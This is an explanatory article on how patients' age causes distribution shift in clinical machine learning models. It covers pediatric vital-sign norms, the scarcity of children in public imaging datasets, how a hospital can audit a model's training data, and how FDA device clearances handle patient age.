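# Clinical machine learning models used on children and older adults: age-based distribution shift

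## How a patient's age changes what a clinical model sees

Clinical machine learning models learn patterns from the records, images or signals of past patients and apply them to new ones, for instance to estimate the risk of sepsis or find a fracture on an X-ray. Developers have trained most of these models on adults (Neeley, Yao and colleagues, *TEDDY*, 2026), but clinicians may also use them on children and the very old. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is applied to, and a difference in patients' ages alone can cause one. For example, a heart rate of 150 beats per minute is ordinary in a newborn but alarming in an adult, so a model trained only on adults will misinterpret a newborn's normal rate.

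*Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* (Sepanski, Godambe and Zaritsky, 2018) tabulates heart rates from about 1.2 million emergency visits by children who went home without being admitted. The median was 153 beats per minute in the first month of life. At age 17 it was 84, and only 1% of patients exceeded 134. The adult early-warning chart used across the UK's National Health Service, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), gives any pulse of 131 or more the maximum of 3 points, and a 3 on any single measurement should prompt an urgent review by a clinician. More than three quarters of the newborns would meet that criterion. The chart would also miss abnormally slow pulses in newborns, because a pulse of 85 scores zero even though 99% of newborns have a pulse above 106. The Royal College of Physicians' *National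 Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) rules out using the score in anyone under 16 because children's bodies can respond differently to acute illness. A committee chose these cut-offs, whereas a machine learning model learns its own from data, but a model trained only on adults has no basis for learning different ones for babies.

### How developers train and score a model

A developer starts with past cases with known answers, such as whether the patient died in the hospital or what a biopsy found, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the answers in the training set. The developer uses the validation set to choose settings and the previously unused test set to estimate performance on new patients. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset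 Shifts as an Early Indicator*, followed these steps to predict death in the hospital from the records of adults at one US medical center. They held back 20% of each year's data for testing and split the rest 70/30 between training and validation. The data included no one under 18, so even an excellent test result would not show how well the model works for children. External validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a place or group that its developers did not use, can show how the model performs for an age group only if those patients include that group.

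Most models output a score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the operating point, the score above which the model flags a patient. Fernández-Narro and colleagues picked the value that maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to this method because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is almost never true in medicine. They would base the operating point on the harms of each kind of error. In their example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs. The relative harm of the two errors can vary from patient to patient, so an operating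 point that suits a 50-year-old may be wrong for a child or a 90-year-old, even where the model's risk estimates are accurate.

Once the operating point is set, one can count the model's right and wrong flags. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the model doesn't flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is usually what a clinician looking at a flag wants to know.

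AUROC and calibration can both be measured without choosing an operating point. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of patients with a predicted risk of 70% have the disease. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of the ovarian model's estimates by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. Similarly, a model used on a new age group may still rank patients sensibly while its predicted risks are far off.

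Models that outline an organ or lesion on a scan need a different measure. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, and ranges from 0 to 1. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same error lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one. If the outline of a square 40 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the left, the Dice score is 0.975, but for a square 10 pixels wide it is 0.90. An infant's organs are small, so part of a drop in Dice score between adults and infants can come from size alone.

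### Three kinds of distribution shift

A patient's age can change the inputs to a model (covariate shift), the frequency of disease (prior shift), or what a given input indicates (concept shift). In the notation of *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025), these are changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X), where X is the input and Y is the answer. The three shifts need different remedies.

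A patient's age affects a model's inputs because both anatomy and scan settings vary with age. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a scoping review, notes that on a chest X-ray an infant's lungs look triangular, the diaphragm sits high and the heart takes up a larger share of the chest. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* describes how radiology teams also lower the radiation dose for children, which makes images noisier, and shorten MRI sequences to reduce or avoid sedation. For later life, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a prostate cancer model trained mostly on younger men scanned with a high-resolution research scanner. In routine use, the patients have a different mix of ages, so their prostates differ in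 size and appearance, and the scanners are weaker. When both differences are present, the model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer.

Castro and colleagues argue that in tasks such as outlining an organ, a model remains valid in principle when only the patients' anatomy differs, provided that the training data cover the range of anatomy in the patients it is used on. This condition is directly relevant to children. Developers can give extra weight to a group that is scarce in the data but not to one that is absent, and nothing guarantees how the model will behave on the absent group.

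The frequency of disease also changes with age. Neeley and colleagues, who modeled children's diagnostic histories, observe that congenital disorders and complications of prematurity have no adult counterpart, while asthma, allergy and epilepsy cluster in childhood. Enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs become more common in older adults. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) trained conventional models to find these two conditions in public collections of chest X-rays. The models missed more disease in younger patients and raised more false alarms in older ones. Averaged over diseased and healthy patients, the odds that a model flagged a patient changed by about 32% per decade of age for enlarged hearts and about 18% for fluid.

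A good model can become useless in an age group solely because of how common the condition is there. For example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be applied to 1,000 patients in each of two age groups.

| | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 990 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
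| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

Positive predictive value equals sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of sensitivity × prevalence and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. The model in the table distinguishes ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups, and its AUROC could be identical, but it would be miscalibrated in the second group. A predicted risk of 50% that is correct in the first group corresponds to a true risk of about 8% in the second, because the odds of illness before the test fall from 1:9 to 1:99. Developers can correct the predictions with Bayes' rule if they know the prevalence in the new group and the disease looks the same there.

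Better cut-offs can also raise positive predictive value. Sepanski and colleagues cite a sepsis screen for children that used vital-sign limits from emergency departments, adjusted for temperature. Its positive predictive value was 48.7%, almost three times that of the consensus criteria, with no loss of sensitivity.

Age shift is harder to correct when it changes what an input means. Some wedging of the vertebrae is normal in growing children, and the same scoping review reports that fracture detectors often misclassify it as a fracture. Young children also have proportionally large hearts, which leads adult-trained models to report cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Hoffmann gives the example of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, which are commonly enlarged in old age but can also be enlarged in children with Canavan disease, a rare inherited brain disorder. A model that learned from adults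 to treat enlargement as a sign of age would be wrong about these children, while one that learned from children to treat it as a sign of disease would raise false alarms in older adults. A disease can also look different at different ages, as sepsis does in premature newborns and teenagers. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift and conclude that no method corrects it without strong assumptions about how the appearance differs. In practice, correcting it means collecting cases from the age group concerned.

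*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that these shifts occur together more often than not. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a test of chest X-ray models, similarly notes that age can affect both how images look and which findings turn up. The *Unified Framework* paper also warns that similar-looking distributions don't prove that no shift exists. For example, two groups may have the same spread of heart rates, but a given rate may imply something different in each group.

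### Why "children" and "over 65" are not single groups

Clinicians commonly distinguish newborns, infants, toddlers, school-age children and adolescents, although regulators disagree on the age cutoffs. The heart rates that Sepanski and colleagues collected show how much these age groups differ. The last column gives the points that the adult chart would assign to the median child, but only as an illustration, because the College excludes these ages.

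| Band (age shown) | Median heart rate | Middle 90% of children | Adult chart points for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn (under 1 month) | 153 | 121–184 | 3 |
| Infant (6 months) | 143 | 111–182 | 3 |
| Toddler (2 years) | 126 | 93–169 | 2 |
| School age (8 years) | 97 | 71–133 | 1 |
| Adolescent (15 years) | 84 | 61–116 | 0 |

An adult cut-off for heart rate would therefore do little harm at 15 years and a great deal at six months. A single result for "patients under 18" averages over that difference and depends on the mix of ages in the sample. O'Sullivan, Anjewierden and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric sex estimation using AI-enabled ECG analysis*, trained a model to identify a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, using data from 90,133 patients aged 18 or under. The overall AUROC was 0.91, but it was 0.98 at ages 15 to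 18, 0.88 at 8 to 14 and 0.65 at 0 to 7. The oldest group made up 46% of the sample.

More data from young children did not appear to solve the problem, since a separate model that O'Sullivan and colleagues trained only on children under 8 reached just 0.63. They suggest that the differences the model relies on largely emerge with puberty, though age was their only measure of puberty. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* reports a similar rise toward the teenage years in 29,408 normal ECGs. However, accuracy in that study was also considerable in newborns and fell in infancy and the school years before climbing, a dip that a single age band from birth to 7 would hide.

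Age is a less reliable guide to health in later life. One 80-year-old may have several chronic illnesses and another may have none. Chronic illness, like childhood, can change what a measurement means. On the standard oxygen scale in the Royal College of Physicians' early warning score, NEWS2, a saturation of 90% scores the maximum 3 points. The same reading scores zero on the second scale, which is for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, usually because of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

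Drugs can also change the signs a model relies on. Beta-blockers, a common treatment for heart disease, slow the pulse, so a patient who is bleeding may never reach the rate that a model associates with danger. Older patients often take many drugs at once, and the effects overlap. Frailty, a loss of the body's reserves, means that an infection one 80-year-old gets over at home can put another in intensive care. Splitting the over-65s into narrower age bands helps somewhat, but anyone testing a model on this group should also consider illnesses, medication and frailty.

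### How age differs from other subgroup variables

The same symptom or shadow on an image can justify a different estimate at 8 and at 80, so a model may be correct to treat age groups differently. For many other variables, a difference between groups is a warning sign, and fairness auditors often check for one. Kurian and colleagues argue that forcing a model to ignore age may discard clinically useful information.

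They also regard the pattern of missed disease in the young and false alarms in the old as a sign that their models relied on age as a shortcut. After one pass through the training data, the correlation between average error and age already exceeded 0.9 in absolute value. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model whose risk estimates were exactly right at every age could show the same pattern. If the disease is more common in old age and the model uses one decision threshold for everyone, it would still tend to flag a larger share of older patients, both ill and healthy, because they would need weaker evidence from the image to cross the threshold.

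A model can also appear to perform well just by distinguishing patients by age. For example, suppose a rule gives a high score to everyone in the 10% group of the predictive-value table and a low score to everyone in the 1% group. This rule has an AUROC of about 0.72 across all 2,000 patients, but it does no better than chance within either group. Neeley and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each child who developed a condition only with children of the same sex and similar age.

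Age is also continuous, whereas most subgroup variables are categorical. A child's physiology doesn't change abruptly on their third birthday, so any age band is a compromise. Narrowing a band reduces the variation it hides but leaves fewer patients in it. According to the review of pediatric interventional radiology, even large multicenter groups become small when divided by age, weight and disease.

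Hospitals nearly always have a patient's date of birth, while their records of ethnicity or income may be incomplete. Software can therefore check age before a model runs, and an audit by age seldom requires collecting new data. This is harder for researchers who work from public data, because *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* found that most public imaging datasets do not report patients' ages.

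## Checking which ages are in the training data

A model learns only from the patients in its training data, so anyone deciding whether to use it on a patient of a given age should first check how old those patients were. The fullest count for public medical images comes from *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets*, a review by Stanley Hua, Lauren Erdman and their colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in April 2026. About 1% of the patients they counted were children. The review's 2025 preprints were titled *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*.

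### How the review counted children

The team first read 46 papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of Medical Imaging with Deep Learning, a machine learning conference, to find out where researchers get their images. Thirty-seven of the papers used public datasets, and 39 did not report patients' ages. Only one applied its method to children. Nine others drew on datasets that included some children, but fewer than 5% of the patients in those datasets were under 18.

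The team then collected datasets from the kinds of sources those papers had used: five large collections, 59 competitions, three benchmarks and the 30 most-cited datasets. They included only X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye) that researchers could download without the provider's individual approval. The approval condition excluded most of the childhood cancer datasets in The Cancer Imaging Archive, which have stricter access controls. The review therefore covers the data a typical developer can easily obtain, and more child data exist than it counts.

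For each dataset, the team recorded the most detailed age information available, using five grades:

1. an age for every patient
2. an age band for every patient, such as 20–30
3. summary statistics, such as an average age in the accompanying paper
4. a description showing that the data came only from adults
5. nothing.

Only the first grade gives an exact count of children at each age. A dataset with an average age of 58, for example, could have a few teenagers or none.

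The October preprint covers 180 datasets. The 117 with enough age information held 489,743 patients, of whom 4,558 (0.9%) were children. The final version covers 203 datasets, according to *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Of these, 135 had usable ages, and 6,026 of their 512,608 patients (1.2%) were children. These are the figures to cite. The share of children rose by about a quarter between the two versions, less than the headline's change from "less than 1%" to "less than 2%" suggests. The total grew by 22,865 patients, and children made up 1,468 (6%) of that increase. The number of child-only datasets fell from six to five, so the team must also have dropped or reclassified at least one.

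According to the October preprint's discussion, most public datasets fail to report ages, but the preprint's counts imply that about a third gave too little information to estimate the share of children. The final version also gives a third. The remaining datasets may still provide little detail, because a dataset's age information could count as "usable" even if it included only an average age or an adults-only label.

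Children accounted for 4% of imaging examinations across seven US healthcare systems in 2016. That is a fairer benchmark for the 1% figure than their share of the US population, about 22%, because children have far fewer scans than adults. Cancer datasets, which contain mostly adults, do not explain the gap, since excluding them raised the preprint's share of children only to 1.1%. The team also warns against treating 4% as a target, because the aim is to have enough children to build and test a safe model.

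### Where the child images come from

The shortage of child images varies greatly by type of scan. The table gives the number of adult images per child image in both versions, and the largest source of child images in the October preprint. When a dataset contained several types of scan but no count for each, the team assumed an even split, so all the ratios are estimates.

| Type of scan | Adult images per child image, October 2025 | Adult images per child image, April 2026 | Largest source of child images, with its share |
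|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 | 6 | EchoNet-Peds, 100% |
| X-ray | 47 | 128 | RSNA Pediatric Bone Age, 70% |
| MRI | 295 | 298 | BONBID-HIE, 77% |
| CT | 302 | 317 | LoDoPaB-CT, 72% |
| Fundus | 2,456 | – | CHASE DB1, 100% |

The April ultrasound figure comes from *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026). Neither this source nor AuntMinnie gives a new ratio for fundus images.

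The last column matters more than the ratios. The child ultrasounds are all videos of the heart, so they don't help with building a model for the abdomen. Most of the child X-rays show hands, which radiologists use to judge how mature a child's bones are. Most of the child MRI scans show newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen. For some purposes, there is almost no data from children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* identified nearly 19,000 MRI images suitable for training models to diagnose disease, and only five of them came from children.

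Relying so heavily on single datasets also makes the ratios unstable. Neither account of the final version explains why the X-ray ratio rose from 47:1 to 128:1. A different treatment of the bone-age images could account for the change, since removing them alone would have raised the earlier ratio to about 157:1. Developers of chest X-ray models would not have lost any useful data, because the bone-age images show hands.

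### How merged datasets lose patients' ages

Developers of large models often combine many public datasets, which the review calls repackaging. Sixteen of the 180 datasets in the October preprint contained data from earlier public datasets. For eight of these, the original data included patients' ages, but *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* found that all eight merged versions left them out. Anyone who downloads one of these merged versions cannot use it to test a model by age or give extra weight to children.

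Missing age information can conceal a shortage of children, as it did with MedSAM, a foundation model that outlines organs and lesions on many types of scan. Its developers merged 26 public datasets into nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines for training, with no information on the distribution of patients' ages. Hua's team went back to the original datasets, found children in only three of them, and estimated that 14 of 8,508 patients were children. That is about one in 600, and too few to include a child for each year of age.

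A newer model, *Medical SAM3* (2026), combines 33 public datasets covering 10 types of image. Its developers converted every example to a standard format consisting of an image, an outline and a short text naming what to outline. This format allows one model to be trained on very different sources, but it has no field for the patient's age, so ages can be lost without anyone deciding to remove them.

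Merging datasets can also bring children into data that developers believe to be adult. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often compared chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients with X-rays of other kinds of pneumonia from a public collection of 5,856 images from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* reports that these patients were all between 1 and 5 years old. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a systematic review, found that 16 of 61 papers had used this collection, commonly without mentioning the children's ages. Since the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well just by telling children from adults.

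*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) makes the same criticism and notes that the rib cages are visibly different in size. One study it lists reported 97% accuracy, but the test images came from the same mixture of sources as the training images, so the shortcut would have worked equally well in the test. These papers show that a high score on such data is no evidence that a model can recognize COVID-19, although they don't prove that any particular model relied on age.

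Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets*, examined 192 datasets and found that only 43% reported age. Some contained undisclosed old X-rays of children. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview from June 2026, warns that poorly documented "remix" datasets can also mislead researchers working on other diseases.

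### Health records and the oldest patients

Models that predict illness from health records have also been trained mainly on adults, often because their developers chose to leave children out. Neeley and colleagues list 12 earlier models of this kind. Eight used only adults, three used mostly adults with some children, and one used children. The largest hospital-record model on the list, Curiosity, was trained on records from 118 million patients in a database run by Epic, a health-records company. Its developers excluded children because they considered children's care too different from that of adults. That choice is defensible, and it makes clear to a hospital that the model was not trained on children, despite the number of patients.

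Neeley and colleagues describe UK Biobank and MIMIC-IV, two of the most widely used sources of health data, as overwhelmingly adult. MIMIC-IV contains hospital and intensive-care records from a medical center in Boston. Publicly available records of children are scarce, and a single hospital often has only part of a child's history. Children with complex conditions visit major centers occasionally but get most of their care from local clinics, whose notes rarely reach those centers. Records of the pregnancy and birth, which can matter a great deal for an infant, are often in the mother's file.

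Age limits can exclude the very old as well. UK Biobank recruited about half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and the oldest began to reach 80 around 2017. Delphi-2M, one of the models on Neeley's list, learned to predict more than 1,000 diagnoses from the data of 400,000 of these volunteers. It could learn about people in their eighties only from the few years of follow-up after the oldest volunteers turned 80, and it could learn very little about people in their nineties.

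Privacy rules also hide the exact ages of the oldest patients. In the United States, the standard checklist for removing identifying details from health records requires hospitals to merge all ages of 90 and over into one group. MIMIC-IV, for example, lists everyone over 89 as 91. Researchers can still count these patients but can't tell a 90-year-old from a 100-year-old.

Hua and Erdman's review counted only people under 18, so it has no comparable figure for people over 80. Summary statistics are a poor substitute for a count. A dataset with an average age of 62 could have one patient in eight over 80, or nobody over 79. Anyone who intends to use a model on very old patients should ask the developer how many patients of that age were in the training data.

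### Datasets made up of children

Several public datasets contain only children, but each covers a narrow set of ages or uses. The main one for chest X-rays is VinDr-PCXR, which covers patients aged 0 to 10 at a large pediatric hospital in Vietnam. AuntMinnie describes it as the only large public collection of its kind. The Guangzhou collection is smaller and stops at age 5, so researchers can't use either one to test a chest X-ray model on teenagers.

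BraTS-PEDs contains MRI scans from 457 children with high-grade gliomas, a fast-growing type of brain tumor. Children's National Hospital's *Advancing clinical deployment of artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* describes how several institutions pooled their cases to create it. It is part of an annual competition that used only adult scans from 2012 to 2022. The Cancer Imaging Archive hosts Pediatric-CT-SEG, which contains 359 CT examinations of the abdomen and pelvis, some also including the chest, with expert outlines of up to 29 structures. These are random cases from routine care, so they are a good test for models that outline children's organs, though they all come from three scanners.

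The bone-age collection came from a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). RSNA permits its use for research, education and other non-commercial purposes, so a company can't simply add it to a product's training data. RSNA also notes that the competition's validation set does not include the children's actual ages. A researcher can use that set to check whether a model agrees with experts about how mature a bone looks, but not whether the model's errors are larger at age 3 than at age 13. Even a dataset that contains only children's images may therefore be unsuitable for analysis by age.

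Such datasets are scarce partly because many serious childhood diseases are rare and the patients are scattered. More than 200 specialized centers in the United States treat the country's thousands of childhood cancer cases, according to Radiology Business' *5 barriers to AI adoption in pediatric cancer imaging*, so a model trained at one center may not work at others. Doctors also avoid exposing children to radiation, which limits the number of CT scans and helps explain why ultrasound, which uses no radiation, has the smallest gap.

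Consent and privacy concerns make data on children harder to collect and share. Research on children has to meet higher standards of consent and safety, which raises its cost. Hospitals may also worry that someone could identify a child from a rare diagnosis and an exact age. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* suggests this fear as one reason that datasets omit ages altogether. US laws have encouraged companies to study drugs and devices in children, but the review identifies no similar policy for medical AI. The shortage is mostly of data that other people can use, not of patients. Neeley and colleagues trained their own model on the records of 1.6 million children from a single hospital in Texas.

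### How to audit a model's data

A hospital is unlikely to receive a standard form that answers all its questions about the training data. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for real uses of five well-known templates for describing datasets. They found 254 documented datasets, but counted only 18 uses of the templates for health data. They also split the STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus on documenting health data, into 51 pieces of information and found that the best template covered 29.

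The hospital will therefore have to ask its own questions. It makes sense to begin with those that could settle the matter quickly:

1. Which datasets did the developer use? The list should include the data behind any foundation model that the developer adapted. For a merged dataset, ask for the original sources, since their documentation may still give the ages.
2. What ages did each dataset admit? If every dataset had a minimum age of 18, the model is adult-trained and there is no need to ask for counts of children. Recruitment limits such as UK Biobank's can answer the same question for the very old.
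3. How many patients were in each age band? Ask for patients and not images, because one person can contribute dozens of images. The bands should be narrow in infancy, when the body changes fastest, and should separate people over 80 from those in their late sixties.
4. In each band, how many patients had the disease, and which hospitals did they come from? This would have exposed the COVID-19 problem at once, because all of the children were in the comparison group.
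5. What are the same figures for the test data, and did any patient appear in both the training and test sets? *Copycats* (2024), a study of how public medical images get copied and reused, stresses the need to keep each patient's images on one side of the split. Merging makes this harder, because the same dataset can enter twice under different names.

The hospital should judge the answers against the patients it treats. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of 10,000 training patients were children. That is 200 children, but if 150 were teenagers and only five were under 1, the model was trained on almost no infants. This skew is common. In two of the large chest X-ray collections that Hua's team used, from the US National Institutes of Health and a hospital in Spain, the few children were mostly older and there were almost no infants.

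If the developer can't or won't provide ages, the hospital should assume that the model has not learned from the relevant age group. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, advises treating missing information about a dataset as a limitation in itself. For children, the assumption will usually be close to the truth when a model was trained on public images, as the review could identify children in only 31 of the 180 datasets. It is less certain for commercial products, because companies often train on private hospital archives, which may contain many more children than public data do. Outsiders cannot check these archives, but a company with such data can easily correct the assumption by releasing a table of patient counts by age.

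An audit can only identify the ages for which there is no reason to trust a model without further testing. It can't show how well the model performs. Some adult-trained models may work on older teenagers, whose bodies are similar to adults', and a model trained on thousands of infants may still perform poorly on them. Caution is justified for chest X-rays of young children. When Hua's team tested adult-trained models on healthy children, the models falsely detected enlarged hearts more often the younger the child was.

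## Checking what a regulator's clearance says about age

After an audit of the ages in the training data, the next step is to check whether a regulator has authorized the model for the patient's age. In the United States this is often unclear, because about 60% of the AI devices on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list have no patient age in their indications for use, the official statement of what a device is for and in whom. Even when the indications include children, the public documents seldom show that anyone tested the device on them.

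### How the FDA authorizes AI devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. To get this clearance, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test results. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the de novo route, which doesn't require a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

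Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined all 952 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. Of these, 925 (97.2%) went through 510(k), 23 through de novo and four through premarket approval. The main reason is that most AI devices pose only moderate risk. Predicates, the older devices that new ones are compared with, are also easy to find because they don't have to use AI. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that an AI device can be equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The 510(k) route is also the fastest, with a median review time of 134 days, compared with 264 for de novo and 349 for premarket approval.

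Under this route, if the predicate's indications mention a type of scan and a disease but no age, a company can write similarly vague indications for its new device. The clearance covers only what the indications state. In its standard letter, the FDA describes a device as "substantially equivalent (for the indications for use stated in the enclosure)". US law generally allows clinicians to use a device on patients outside those indications, which is called off-label use, but the FDA has not reviewed the device for such patients.

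Clearance is weak evidence of benefit at any age. Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. Researchers had studied only three devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not legally a device, so a hospital may find no clearance to check.

### Age rules for drugs and devices

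US law requires far more information about age for drugs than for devices. The labeling rules for prescription drugs (21 CFR part 201) call for information on use in children and in people aged 65 and over, while the rules for devices (21 CFR part 801) don't require any statement about age. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 also lets the FDA require studies of children for many new drugs, and the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 gives drug companies that do such studies six more months of protection from competitors.

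Section 515A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, requires some device makers to provide information about children. It applies to premarket approval and to the humanitarian device exemption, a route for devices that treat rare conditions. Applicants must describe any groups of children who have the condition the device is meant for and estimate their number, if that information is readily available. They don't have to test the device on those children, and the FDA may rely on adult data where the disease or the device's effect is similar enough in adults and children. The requirement doesn't cover 510(k) clearance, so it applies to very few AI devices.

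Even the stricter routes used for high-risk devices don't guarantee tests on children. In *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025) studied 101 devices, mostly without AI, that the FDA had reported to Congress as pediatric. Only 33 had study summaries that showed any participants under 18, and two of those 33 had just one such participant, a 17-year-old. Seven devices had indications for under-18s although their summaries described only adults or gave no ages. In one case, the trial enrolled older adults weighing at least 36 kg, while one version of the device was for children aged 1 to 8 weighing no more than 25 kg. Extrapolating from adults may have been reasonable for some of these devices, but a clinician could not tell that from the indications.

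### How many AI devices have indications for children

Two research teams have counted the AI devices authorized for children, and their headline figures differ widely. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 149 of 876 devices (17.0%), while Zapotoczny and colleagues counted 42 of 952 (4.4%). Both teams defined children as under 18.

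The difference comes mainly from how each team treated general wording. Brewster's team counted any device whose FDA documents explicitly included children. The 4.4% figure covers only devices with specific ages for children, such as "2 years and older", and leaves out 102 with general wording such as "all ages" or "adult and pediatric patients". Adding those 102 gives 144 devices, or 15.1%, close to Brewster's figure.

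| | Brewster and colleagues | Zapotoczny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on the list | 876 | 952 |
| Specific ages for children | not counted separately | 42 (4.4%) |
| General wording that includes children | not counted separately | 102 (10.7%) |
| All devices that include children | 149 (17.0%) | 144 (15.1%) |
| Adults only | 292 (33.3%) | 237 (24.9%) |
| No mention of age or of children | 435 (49.7%) | 565 (59.3%) |

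The adults-only figure of 237 in the last column excludes 35 devices that also had specific ages for children. The column omits six devices, four because they had no indications statement and two because they were for fetuses. Brewster's team probably found more adults-only devices because it read the approval documents more broadly, while the later study classified devices by their indications alone.

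The two counts also match by medical specialty. Combining specific and general wording, the later study found 13 neurology devices and 10 cardiovascular devices that included children, the same numbers as Brewster's team. The later paper's text gives 14 cardiovascular devices with specific ages for children, but its table gives four. Four is correct, because it matches the stated 9.5% of 42, and adding the six cardiovascular devices with general wording makes 10, as in Brewster's count.

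The 17% figure is the better estimate of how many devices a company may market for children, while 4.4% is the share whose indications let a clinician check whether a particular child's age is covered. The first device with specific ages for children appeared in 2015, and the first exclusively for children in 2020. Only five distinct products were exclusively for children, and 10 of the 18 medical specialties, including ophthalmology and pathology, had no device with specific ages for children.

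Brewster's team also looked for evidence that companies had tested their devices on children. Among the 149 devices that included children:

- 28 (18.8%) had test data that included children
- 22 (14.8%) had test data from adults only
- 99 (66.4%) had documents that did not show whether the test data included children.

The unclear cases include devices for which the company gave only an average age. Some of the 99 companies may have tested children without reporting it, since the public summary is much shorter than the full application. The 22 devices tested only on adults are harder to excuse. They make up 44% of the 50 devices for which we know whether children were tested, although companies that tested children may have been more likely to report ages. For the 102 devices with general wording, Zapotoczny's team found no registered trial that could show whether children took part.

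### Conflicting definitions of a child and missing upper limits

US regulations define "pediatric" in several ways. The FDA counts everyone under 22 as pediatric for devices, but only ages 0 to 16 for drugs. A 19-year-old is therefore a pediatric patient when the FDA reviews an X-ray device and an adult when it reviews a drug. Federal research rules define children as people below the legal age of consent for the treatment or procedure involved, which varies by state.

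Because the device definition of "pediatric" covers patients under 22, a product for adults can look like one for children. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 AI devices indicated for some patients under 22, but 74 of those were only for patients 18 or older. Of the 101 high-risk devices in the FDA's reports to Congress, 51 were not for anyone under 18. A hospital that sees "pediatric" in a company's brochure should ask for the youngest age in the device's indications, in years or months.

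Indications rarely include an upper age limit. Of the 948 AI devices with an indications statement, 156 had a numerical lower limit, but only 22 of those also had a numerical upper limit. The other 134 used open-ended wording such as "18 years and older". Under that wording, using the device on a 95-year-old is not off-label, even if the company tested no one over 70. Neither count of AI devices examined how many companies had tested people over 65. The indications usually permit use on the very old, but only the ages of the test patients can show whether evidence supports it.

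### The evidence behind devices cleared for children

The evidence for an age range is usually in the summary that the company submits for publication. Readers can find it by looking up the device in the FDA's 510(k) database. For example, the record for BoneView, which finds fractures on X-rays, lists the company, the dates and the decision, but no patient ages. It links to the summary, which gives the indications and describes the tests.

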